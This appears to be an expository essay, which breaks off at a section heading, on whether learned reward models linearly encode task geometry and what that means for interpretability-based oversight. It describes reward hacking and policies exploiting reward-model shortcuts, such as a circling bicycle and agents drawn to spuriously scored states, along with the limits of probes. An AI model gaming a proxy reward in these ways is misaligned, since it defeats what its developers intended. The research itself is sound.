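# Why a learned reward model may not hold a clean linear representation of task-relevant geometry, and what that means for oversight by interpretability

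## Reward models, linear probes and three questions about a quantity

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement, by estimating how highly people would rate it. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a second network, the policy, to behave in ways that earn high scores. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a policy trained extensively to raise it will also learn behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

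Reward models exist because most goals are hard to write down as a formula. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker, whose hand-written reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Few tasks can be divided into such simple terms, and a slightly wrong formula can lead to reward hacking, where the policy collects the reward without doing the task. Learning the reward from people's judgements avoids the need for a formula, but the criterion is then spread over millions or billions of weights, where no one can simply look it up.

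Interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute internally, might recover some of it. Suppose a robot's reward should depend on the distance between its gripper and a cup. If the reward model stores that distance in some simple form, an overseer can read it and check whether the score falls as the distance grows. Many current tools assume the simplest form, a single direction in the space of the network's internal states. Networks do not always store things that way, and a failed search is hard to interpret until we define "store".

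### Training on comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training turns many such choices into a scoring function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard recipe from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which assumes that every item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0 and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, gives

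P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training then looks for the network weights that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. That is the same as minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two responses get equal scores, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither, and a score of 3 can be interpreted only relative to other scores.

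Robotics uses the same formula with segments of movement instead of texts. *RENEW* (2026) describes a version in which an annotator compares two trajectory segments and may declare a tie, which is recorded as a label of 0.5.

When answers are either right or wrong, developers can also train an outcome reward model. It learns from individual responses, each labeled 1 if correct and 0 if not, and predicts at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) whether the answer will turn out correct. Developers can instead pair a right answer with a wrong one and apply the comparison loss above. The textbook classes the result as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, although its "preferences" record which answer is correct.

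### From activation to score

To build a reward model for text, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, the backbone. They attach a small linear layer, the reward head, that outputs one number where the original model would have predicted the next token. The backbone processes the prompt and the response together, layer by layer. At each layer it computes, for each token, a long vector of numbers called an activation. The head takes the activation h at the last layer and the last token, and computes

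r = w · h + b.

The weight vector w is the reward direction. The score rises as h moves along w and doesn't change as h moves at right angles to it. Nadaf (2026) builds every tool in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, around this vector. One of the two models he examines, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so its score depends on one direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of its final activations. The other, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate objectives and weights them differently for different prompts, so it has no single w, and the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead.

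Not every current reward model has such a head. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a move towards language models that write out their judgements, and then towards judges that follow an explicit checklist, partly because a bare score hides the reasons behind it. It adds that judges without a checklist often make up critiques to justify a biased verdict. But scalar models remain strong. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that they lead two standard reward-model benchmarks, and the best 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained with the Bradley–Terry approach, scores 97.8 on one of them, RewardBench.

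Because the reward model's head is linear, whatever quantity the score equals lies along a single direction in the last activation. If the score were exactly minus the distance to the goal, the distance would therefore be linearly available at the last layer. The positions that determine the distance, such as those of the gripper and the cup, need not be linearly represented there, and neither they nor the distance need be linearly represented at any earlier layer. There is also no guarantee that the score equals minus the distance.

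### What a designer would look for

Task geometry means the positions, distances, angles and layout on which success at a task depends. Some rewards contain it openly. For a task with a known goal state g, Yu and colleagues contrast a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from along the way, with a reward of the form

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)),

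where φ and ψ map the current state and the goal into a common space and d measures how far apart they are there. Anyone who wants to know what this reward depends on can start from the formula, though if φ and ψ are themselves learned there is still something to inspect.

A reward model trained on comparisons has no built-in variable for distance. If annotators prefer clips in which a robot's gripper ends up closer to a cup, the network may learn to compute that distance, or it may compute something correlated with it in those clips, such as how much of the cup the gripper hides from the camera. Both can fit the training pairs, but they diverge when a policy starts optimising the reward, which is why it is useful to inspect the network before then.

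The same applies to intended quantities that aren't geometric. A developer who wants to reward correct answers would like to find correctness represented in the activations, separately from length, confidence and polish. Correctness has no units, but the developer can code it as 1 or 0 and search for it in the same way.

### Linear probes, and a point on a square

The usual instrument for the search is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from many inputs for which the true value of the quantity, y, is available from elsewhere (a simulator, say, or an answer key), and fits a linear regression that predicts it:

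ŷ = u · h + c.

For a yes-or-no quantity the probe is a linear classifier instead. The network's own weights stay fixed; only u and c are fitted. The usual measure of success for a number is R², the share of the variance in y that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of ŷ) / (variance of y).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the mean. R² can be negative on inputs left out of the fit.

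A toy case shows how misleading R² can be. A point (x, y) is drawn uniformly from the square [−1, 1]², and the goal is at the centre. The designer wants a reward of −d, where d = √(x² + y²) is the distance to the goal. Suppose some layer of the reward model holds just the raw coordinates, so h = (x, y).

The slopes of the best linear probe for d depend on how each coordinate covaries with d. For every point (x, y) there is a mirror point (−x, y), equally likely and equally far from the centre, so their contributions to the covariance, x·d and −x·d, cancel. The same argument works for y, so both slopes are zero. The best probe therefore predicts the average distance, about 0.765, for every point on the square. Its R² is 0, and more data would not raise it, even though x and y completely determine d.

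Now let the layer also hold the squares, so that h = (x, y, x², y²). The weights (0, 0, 1, 1) give x² + y², which is exactly d², so a linear probe for the squared distance has an R² of 1. The distance itself is still not a linear function of the activation, but the best linear probe for it reaches an R² of about 0.95, and its root-mean-square error drops from 0.285 to about 0.064. The squares add no information about the point, since they are computed from its coordinates, but they let a linear probe closely estimate d, which it could not detect before.

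### Present, readable, used

A statement like "the reward model represents distance" can therefore mean different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

One question is whether the quantity is present at all. It is present if the activation determines it, however long the calculation needed to recover it. This is a weak requirement for models that take in text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformer language models, the kind used as backbones, map different input texts to different activations, and it gave an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. A reward model changes only the output layer, so the result plausibly carries over. If it does, everything the text determines is present, including whether a long proof in it is valid.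 *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had already concluded that a network's word representations contain as much information about grammar as the original sentence does, so finding that information in them is not a discovery. For models that take in images, the quantity may be absent because the goal may be outside the frame.

Is it readable? This only makes sense relative to a reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which carry full information about the enemy's plans in the classical sense and are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. They define usable information relative to a class of predictors, and show that for linear predictors with fixed noise it comes down to R² times the variance of the target. The definition that *A Phenomenology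 of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives, in a study of networks that control robots from images and instructions, follows the same idea. Fix a class V of readouts and a tolerance ε. A quantity z is realized in the activation a, relative to V and ε, if

inf over γ in V of E[ distance(γ(a), z) ] ≤ ε.

A quantity is readable if the best readout in V gets within ε of its true value on average, and linearly readable if this holds when V contains only linear maps plus a constant. On the square, whether d is readable depends on both V and ε. With a root-mean-square error of up to 0.1 allowed, d is linearly readable from (x, y, x², y²) but not from (x, y). With only 0.05 allowed, it is linearly readable from neither. If V also includes the readout that squares x and y, adds the squares and takes the root, d is readable from both with no error.

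The choice of inputs matters just as much, and so does the exact description of the quantity. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear representation has no definite content unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white were 62 to 75 per cent accurate. Probes trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99 per cent at one of the middle layers. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms that the first researchers to look had not tried.

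Is the quantity used? To test this, we change its encoding inside the network and check whether the score changes as expected. The philosophical literature on representation also distinguishes using information from merely containing it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criterion that the system must use the information to perform its task. Suppose that the last layer consists of the four numbers (x, y, x², y²) and that w = (0, 0, −1, −1). The score is then −d², which ranks any two points in the same order as −d. A probe reads x from this layer perfectly, with an R² of 1, but changing the first entry has no effect on the score, while changing the third does. So x is readable at this layer but unused, left over from the earlier step that computed x².

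In a real network, the head's weights settle this only at the last layer. Earlier on, every change passes through many more nonlinear steps, and Nadaf warns that what a component adds along w need not match how the score changes when the component is removed. Researchers therefore intervene on the network, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two common ways to do so in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. One is to delete the direction that a probe found from the activation and check whether the output gets worse. The other is activation patching, in which researchers take the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction on one input, insert it while the network processes another input, and check whether the output shifts accordingly. Patching comes closer to showing that the network acts on the quantity, since deletion can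 miss a quantity that the network stores twice.

### The shape a quantity traces

Readability leaves out one more thing. Hold everything else about the input fixed, vary only the quantity of interest, and the activations trace out a path. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry* calls this path, together with the map that produces it, the realized geometry of the quantity. Formally, for a quantity z_i in a context c, it is the image of

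φ_i(v; c) = E[ a | z_i = v, all other quantities = c ]

as v runs over its possible values. A two-valued quantity gives two points, and a distance gives a curve.

The curve can be far from straight even when a linear probe works perfectly. The paper's example is the map φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t). The first entry is t itself, so a linear probe reads it without error, but the path is a helix. This doesn't affect someone who only wants to monitor t, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to change it. At t = 0 the activation is (0, 1, 0). Moving it by π along the probe's direction gives (π, 1, 0), which the probe reads as π, but the actual activation at t = π is (π, −1, 0). The network never produces the edited vector for any input, so we don't know what later layers will do with it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point more abstractly,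 distinguishing a probe, which is a rule for measuring activations, from a direction, which is a way of moving them. These are different mathematical objects even when the same list of numbers describes both.

On the square, the raw coordinates show the opposite combination. If the angle from the centre is fixed and d increases, h = (x, y) moves outwards along a straight line, which is the simplest possible realized geometry. But the line points in a different direction for each angle, and a linear probe uses a single direction for all of them.

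### What "clean" adds to "linear"

A designer who hopes to inspect a reward model usually wants more than a probe that predicts a quantity with a high R². From here on, a linear encoding is called clean if the quantity is represented along one direction or within a small subspace, if that direction or subspace stays the same across contexts, and if it encodes little else.

Stability across contexts is the requirement that ordinary probing most easily misses. Suppose the researcher collects only points from the right-hand quarter of the square, between the two diagonals. There, a point further from the centre is nearly always further to the right, so a linear probe on the raw coordinates predicts d with an R² of about 0.90. On points from the left-hand quarter, the same probe predicts negative distances and ranks the points almost exactly backwards. Most people who saw only the first result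 would report that the layer encodes distance. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot policies, calls a quantity weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on fresh inputs of the kind the probe was fitted to, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, still works after a deliberate change to the factors on which the quantity depends. Oversight needs strong decodability, because a policy under optimisation will produce behaviour unlike the training clips.

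A separate problem is that one entry of the activation can mix distance with other features. Suppose the marker at the centre of the square is red half the time, and one entry holds d, plus 0.3 whenever the marker is red. A probe on that entry alone still gets an R² of about 0.78, but an auditor who sees the entry rise cannot tell whether the point moved away or the marker turned red. An edit meant to alter the distance would also be indistinguishable from a colour change to any later layer that reads only this entry.

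Running the regression the other way measures how much else the activations contain. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) predict the activations from the quantities and measure the share of the activations' variance this explains. They tested this on points drawn from the same square, using the coordinates as the quantities. In an untrained network with random weights, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the layer was about 100 units wide, because with enough random nonlinear features nearly any smooth function of the input becomes linearly readable. But the coordinates explained only about a fifth of the variance in that network's activations. In a trained network 1,024 units wide, they explained 99% of the variance when training included a strong penalty on large weights (weight decay), and 78% without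 the penalty. The forward R² was 1.000 for both trained networks, so the ordinary probe could not distinguish them.

Their definition of a linear world model requires the chosen quantities to account for most of the variance in the activations. That is too strict for a reward model, which also has to register grammar, tone and many other things, so a low reverse score would hardly be a fault there. For oversight, it is enough if the few directions that carry the intended quantity carry little else. In the four-number layer on the square, the combination x² + y² meets that standard for squared distance, because one fixed set of weights reads it everywhere on the square and nothing else contributes to the reading. The layer with only x and y has the same information but fails the standard, because no fixed weighting of x and y gives squared distance across the whole square.

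## What preference training leaves undetermined

Many scoring functions can predict the same set of human choices. Some differences between these functions don't change how a policy trained on them would behave. They still matter to someone looking inside the network for a particular quantity, since one function may depend on the distance to the goal and another may not.

### A constant for every prompt

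The constant that cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss need not be the same for every prompt, because the two responses in a pair normally share a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if

r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

for some function f of the prompt x alone, where y is the response. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices. They also lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The policy only ever chooses among responses to one prompt, and f(x) is the same for all of them.

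For a robot, the starting scene corresponds to the prompt. Suppose the score is −d + f(scene), where d is the distance to the goal and f reflects how cluttered the table is. Within any one scene, the score tracks distance perfectly. But if a researcher pools many scenes, and f varies independently of d with three times its standard deviation, the score explains only 10% of the variance in d. Subtracting each scene's average score and average distance first would raise this to 100%.

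Comparisons between responses to different prompts would reduce these constants to one for the whole model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within a prompt, although that is the common practice. Their argument for comparing across prompts is instead that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes.

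### Order without spacing

At distances d of 1, 2 and 3, the reward −d gives −1, −2 and −3, while −d² gives −1, −4 and −9. The ranking is the same, but the gaps are 1 and 1 for −d and 3 and 5 for −d². An annotator who compares single states and never makes a mistake would give the same answers under either reward, or any other that falls as d rises.

Mistakes in people's choices help distinguish the reward −d from −d², even though both rank states in the same order. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward is −d, they pick the nearer state 73% of the time, whether the two states are at distances 1 and 2 or 2 and 3. If the reward is −d², they pick it 95% of the time for the first pair and 99% for the second. The two rewards can therefore be told apart if each pair is judged many times. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*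 (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward can't be detected from various kinds of data, and proves that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more tightly than error-free ones.

Their proof assumes unlimited data and annotators whose errors follow the formula exactly. In practice, as Sun and colleagues point out, annotators usually judge each response only once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. Nobody can then measure how often people would prefer one response to another, and the model has to estimate that rate from similar pairs. The formula is also an assumption, and the same choices imply different gaps if annotators' biases follow a normal distribution instead of the one behind Bradley–Terry.

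Comparisons of longer clips reveal some of the spacing between rewards even when people make no errors. Suppose people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards of its states. One clip stays at distance 2 for two steps, and another visits distance 1 and then distance 3. With reward −d, both clips total −4, but with −d² they total −8 and −10, so people prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments error-free rankings of clips determine the reward up to a positive multiple, while in others any order-preserving change to the reward that keeps zero at zero leaves the rankings the same.

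Sun and colleagues argue that the spacing between reward values doesn't matter for picking the best of several responses, since any strictly increasing transformation of the reward picks the same one. Spacing does matter when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a robot that maximizes average reward might have to choose between ending at distance 2 for certain and an even chance of ending at distance 1 or 3. If the reward is −d, where d is the distance, the robot is indifferent. It takes the certain option if the reward is −d² (−4 against an average of −5), and gambles if the reward is −√d (−1.41 against an average of −1.37).

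A linear probe's error depends on the spacing of values as well as their order. On the square from the previous section, a linear readout of a layer holding x, y, x² and y² can give squared distance exactly, but distance d only approximately. A network that only has to get the order right may compute whichever function of distance is easiest given its features. A linear probe for d would then show some error even though the network ranks every pair correctly.

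### Progress instead of distance

A further freedom comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function of the state, and the discount γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 1 and Φ = −d, the extra reward is d(s) − d(s′), the progress made towards the goal in that step.

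If a robot earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, going straight in from distance 3 takes three steps and earns 97. Stepping back to distance 4 first takes five steps and earns 95. The progress terms add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the direct route and −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the detour, so the totals become 100 and 98 and the direct route still leads by 2. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) prove the general case in the same way. Shaping lowers the best total obtainable after each action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The undiscounted case also requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state where the potential is zero, as −d is at the goal.

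The penalty for moving away is essential. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term can make the learned policy suboptimal without further assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extended this to cases where the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge of how the environment behaves.

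Computing progress towards a goal requires less information than computing the distance to it. Over a short step, progress is roughly the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between the movement and the direction of the goal. A gripper that moves 1 cm straight towards a cup makes 1 cm of progress whether the cup is 5 cm or 50 cm away. A network could estimate this progress from two successive frames without computing the distance to the cup.

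Whether preference data permit the swap depends on what annotators compare. Suppose clip A shows the robot moving from distance 5 to distance 4, and clip B shows it resting at distance 1. Under the unshaped reward, the clips tie. With the progress term, A scores 1 higher, and people should choose it 73% of the time. Under a reward of −d for the final state, B scores 3 higher, and people should choose it 95% of the time. Comparing clips can therefore distinguish these rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every transition that can happen. But when all clips have the same length, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out, and that constant can change behaviour by rewarding the agent for prolonging an episode or cutting it short.

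Comparisons of complete trajectories leave more of the reward undetermined. Over a whole trajectory the shaping terms sum to −Φ(start), so they cancel when the trajectories being compared share a starting state. Shaping then only adds a constant for each prompt. If comparisons also mix different starting states, the terms cancel only if the potential is equal at all of them.

| Change to the reward | Effect on comparisons | Effect on optimal policies |
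|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | None within a prompt; changes comparisons across prompts | None |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Keeps the order; changes Bradley–Terry choice frequencies | None, unless training also penalises drift from a reference model |
| An order-preserving change to state rewards, such as −d to −d² | Keeps error-free rankings of single states; changes choice frequencies and can change rankings of clips | Can change them, except where the policy simply picks the best of several certain outcomes |
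| Potential-based shaping | Changes comparisons of clips; keeps those of complete trajectories if the potential is equal at their starts | None |

If a model trained on clips learns to reward progress, the cause is therefore more likely to be the annotators' preferences than a gap in the data. An annotator asked which clip looks better may well prefer a gripper approaching the cup to one resting nearer to it. In that case, the designer who expected the reward to be −d was wrong about what people were judging, and failing to find distance in the model would be the correct result.

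### Shortcuts in games and simulated robots

Real datasets cover only some situations, so a reward model can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but are not the intended quantity. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found several in what they believed to be the first application of neural-network interpretability to reward functions. They fitted networks directly to the true reward on an expert's moves, which should reproduce that reward more faithfully than fitting to noisy human preferences would.

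Their simplest environment was an 11 × 11 greyscale grid with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earned 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the reward network took the images before and after each move as input. The researchers computed the gradient of the network's predicted reward with respect to every pixel to produce a saliency map, which shows where a small change would alter the output most. Almost all the sensitivity was in the second image. They found this odd because the true reward depends on the goal's position in the first image and whether the agent covers that position in the second.

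They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in the second image and 1 otherwise. They confirmed this with hand-made inputs. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and let the agent cover the first, the output was close to 0, and with many goals on the grid it was strongly negative. The rule doesn't use position or distance, but it closely matched the true reward throughout the training environment.

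For two Atari games, they instead blurred patches of the screen and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, and blurring the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest. Seaquest's display updates at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed, whereas Breakout's display updates one step too late to be useful.

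The same experiments suggest a weakness in saliency methods, which treat every change in output as equally important even though some changes hardly affect the policy. In a version of the grid with goals in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, which is nothing like the true values. Yet policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored highest. After the researchers removed Seaquest's score display, the learned reward became noisy, but a policy trained on it earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was present. Multiplying all rewards by a large number changes the output greatly without changing the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may redirect the policy while barely changing the output. The no-visible-goal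 rule could still fail badly in other environments. If some object erased all the goal blocks when touched, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found similar failures in rewards learned from comparisons. Adding distractor features, which can correlate with the reward but do not cause it, led policies into situations much less like the training data.

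Such faults can stay hidden because the reward model and the policy usually train together. The policy produces clips, annotators compare them, the reward model updates, and the policy trains again. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. They generated the comparisons from the true reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, so the label noise was exactly what the theory assumes. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is just a weighted combination of forward speed and control cost. Training the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but made the new policy perform worse.

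They suggest that poor coverage explains the result. A well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the 2,000 comparisons contained little about the clumsy movement that every new policy starts with. Poor coverage would also reconcile the result with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which requires comparisons covering every possible transition.

A second task shows more directly how learned rewards can fail outside the training data. A 20 × 20 grid had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and single reward networks gave spuriously high scores to some states there. Some new policies trained on these networks earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, extra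 training of the original policy caused no comparable failures, so the problem depends on the task.

### Shortcuts in language reward models

For text, the shortcuts are mostly stylistic, partly because preference labels correlate with stylistic features. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like expressions. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding surface features that predict the labels in a text dataset, examined RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features such as length and formatting, not particular words. In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The analysis did not involve a reward model, so it is evidence that shortcuts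 are available, but not that models use them.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* that reward models overfit to length and an overly agreeable tone. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's intent from the response, and used the reconstruction error as an additional training signal for reward models built on two Gemma-2 language models. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The gain suggests that ordinary preference training made too little use of the prompt, although an extra training signal could help for other reasons.

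### The same data, two kinds of reward model

A more controlled comparison holds the data fixed and changes only how the model computes its score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an explicit reward model is one with a linear reward head. An implicit reward model has no head, and its score is

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the probability that the language model gives to response y after preference training, π_ref is its probability before, and β is a fixed constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* had proved that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form. The implicit model can thus in principle express any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. What it learns from a given dataset is another matter.

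Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, labeled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, labeled as rejected. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were again right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, meaning they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

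The explanation lies in how one training step affects other responses. If the backbone stays fixed, a step on one pair changes the explicit score of a new response by

Δr = η g · (h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)),

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly. A paraphrase with an activation close to that of the chosen response therefore gains, whatever words it uses. In the implicit model the change also depends on which tokens the two responses share. Words that would fit the same place compete for probability, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely.

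An older explanation was that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but generated no valid cycles, so they had learned to recognise correct answers without learning to generate them.

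In tests with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models handled paraphrased and translated responses better than implicit ones, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

### How far varied data and pretraining help

Supporters of preference training can reply that these freedoms are much narrower in practice, because developers can vary the data and start from a backbone that already has useful features. For instance, some training images with two goals would have contradicted the no-visible-goal rule in Michaud and colleagues' grid. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. They add that most sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities, so collecting data from several environments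 may help more.

The paraphrase test shows that pretrained features matter. Agreement already had a consistent effect on the backbone's activations, and the explicit models used that effect to generalize. If correctness has a similarly consistent effect, a reward head can learn it from relatively few examples.

The same mechanism also applies to shortcuts. Suppose the chosen response exceeds the rejected one by 1 unit along a direction for correctness and by 2 units along a separate direction for length. After one training step, a head that starts at zero will weight length twice as heavily as correctness. Adding pairs in which the longer answer is wrong would fix this, but adding more data of the same kind would not. Developers have to know about a shortcut before they can deliberately collect pairs that counter it.

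Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the backbone's output, a Bradley–Terry model's scores converge to that reward, up to a constant, as comparisons accumulate. The main factor in their error bound shrinks as n^(−a/(a+D)), where n is the number of comparisons, a depends mainly on smoothness, and D is the number of dimensions. With a = 2 and D = 4,096, halving that factor takes 2^2049 times as many comparisons. Real rewards probably depend on far fewer dimensions, which would make learning much faster, but that depends on the backbone's features, and no number of comparisons can guarantee it.

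Even full convergence would determine only the model's scores. Two networks can assign the same score to every input, and so have the same loss, while computing different intermediate quantities.

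## How a single output score compresses the layers below it

The score depends on a single direction of the last activation, so the contents of the other 4,095 dimensions in a typical reward model don't affect the training loss. But training usually also penalises large weights, which tends to shrink activations towards zero in dimensions that don't affect the score. A probe near the output may then fail to find the task geometry even if the model used it to compute the score.

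### The derivation with free features

Suppose training could choose the last activation h for every input directly, along with the reward direction w, instead of computing h from the input. Researchers call this the unconstrained features model. Training then minimises

average of [ loss + (λ_H/2)|h|² ] + (λ_W/2)|w|²,

where λ_H and λ_W set the strength of the penalties on the size of the activations and of w.

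An activation h is the sum of a part along w and a part h⊥ at right angles to w. Since w · h⊥ = 0, h⊥ has no effect on the score, but it adds |h⊥|² to the squared length of h. With w = (1, 0), for example, the activations (2, 3) and (2, 0) both score 2, but their squared lengths are 13 and 4. Removing a nonzero h⊥ therefore lowers the penalty without changing the loss, so at the optimum every activation lies on the line through the origin along w.

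This argument holds for any loss that depends on the activations only through their scores, such as squared error or the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(w · h_chosen − w · h_rejected).

The loss does determine where on the line each activation ends up. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) solves the squared-error case exactly. Each activation's distance from the origin is proportional to how far its target is from the average target. The penalties also pull the predictions towards the average, multiplying their deviations from it by 1 − √(λ_H λ_W)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the targets. If the target is −d on the square from the first section, σ is 0.285, and penalties of 0.01 each give a factor of about 0.96. The layer then holds only a slightly shrunken copy of the distance.

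Bradley–Terry training can remove even more information. If every response appears in only one pair, then for a given w the minimisation problem is the same for each pair, and its solution gives all chosen responses the activation a·w and all rejected responses −a·w. A clip that ends 1 cm from the cup and one that ends 20 cm away would have identical activations if each had won its only comparison. Scores spread out again if responses appear in several comparisons with mixed results. Comparisons alone don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's scores, but the size penalty removes this freedom by making the two scores in each pair sum to zero.

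Andriopoulos and colleagues show that, without any penalty, h⊥ can take any value. But *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) proves that even as both penalties shrink to zero in a fixed proportion, the optimum approaches the solution without h⊥.

### What disappears on the square

Suppose the last layer of a reward model for the square has collapsed in this way and holds only d. All points on a circle around the goal then have the same activation, so a probe for x must predict the same value for all of them. Positive and negative values of x are equally common on the circle, so the best prediction is 0, and no probe, however complicated, can get an R² above 0. A nonlinear probe could recover d from the raw coordinates, but it can't recover x from this layer because the layer no longer contains the position.

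A probe can still partly predict some functions of position. By symmetry, x² averages d²/2 over the points at distance d, so the best nonlinear probe for x² reaches an R² of 0.5. The layer holds no copy of the horizontal position, but someone who saw that result might think it held a poor one.

Reinforcement learning has a close parallel in the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an ideal critic representation separates states by their value, which isn't enough information to choose an action. Likewise, on the circle, knowing the distance doesn't tell a robot which way to move.

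Collapse preserves the score, but the designer may want to read a different quantity. Suppose the score is −d − v/2, where d is the robot's distance and v is its speed. A robot at distance 2 moving at speed 2 scores −3, and so does a robot standing still at distance 3. If the last layer keeps only the score, the distance can't be recovered from that layer, even though the score depends on distance exactly as intended.

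In real networks the collapse is only approximate, so it can be consistent with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that language models map different texts to different activations. The activations may still contain information about the position, but in differences too small for a practical probe to distinguish from noise.

### Where free features idealize real networks

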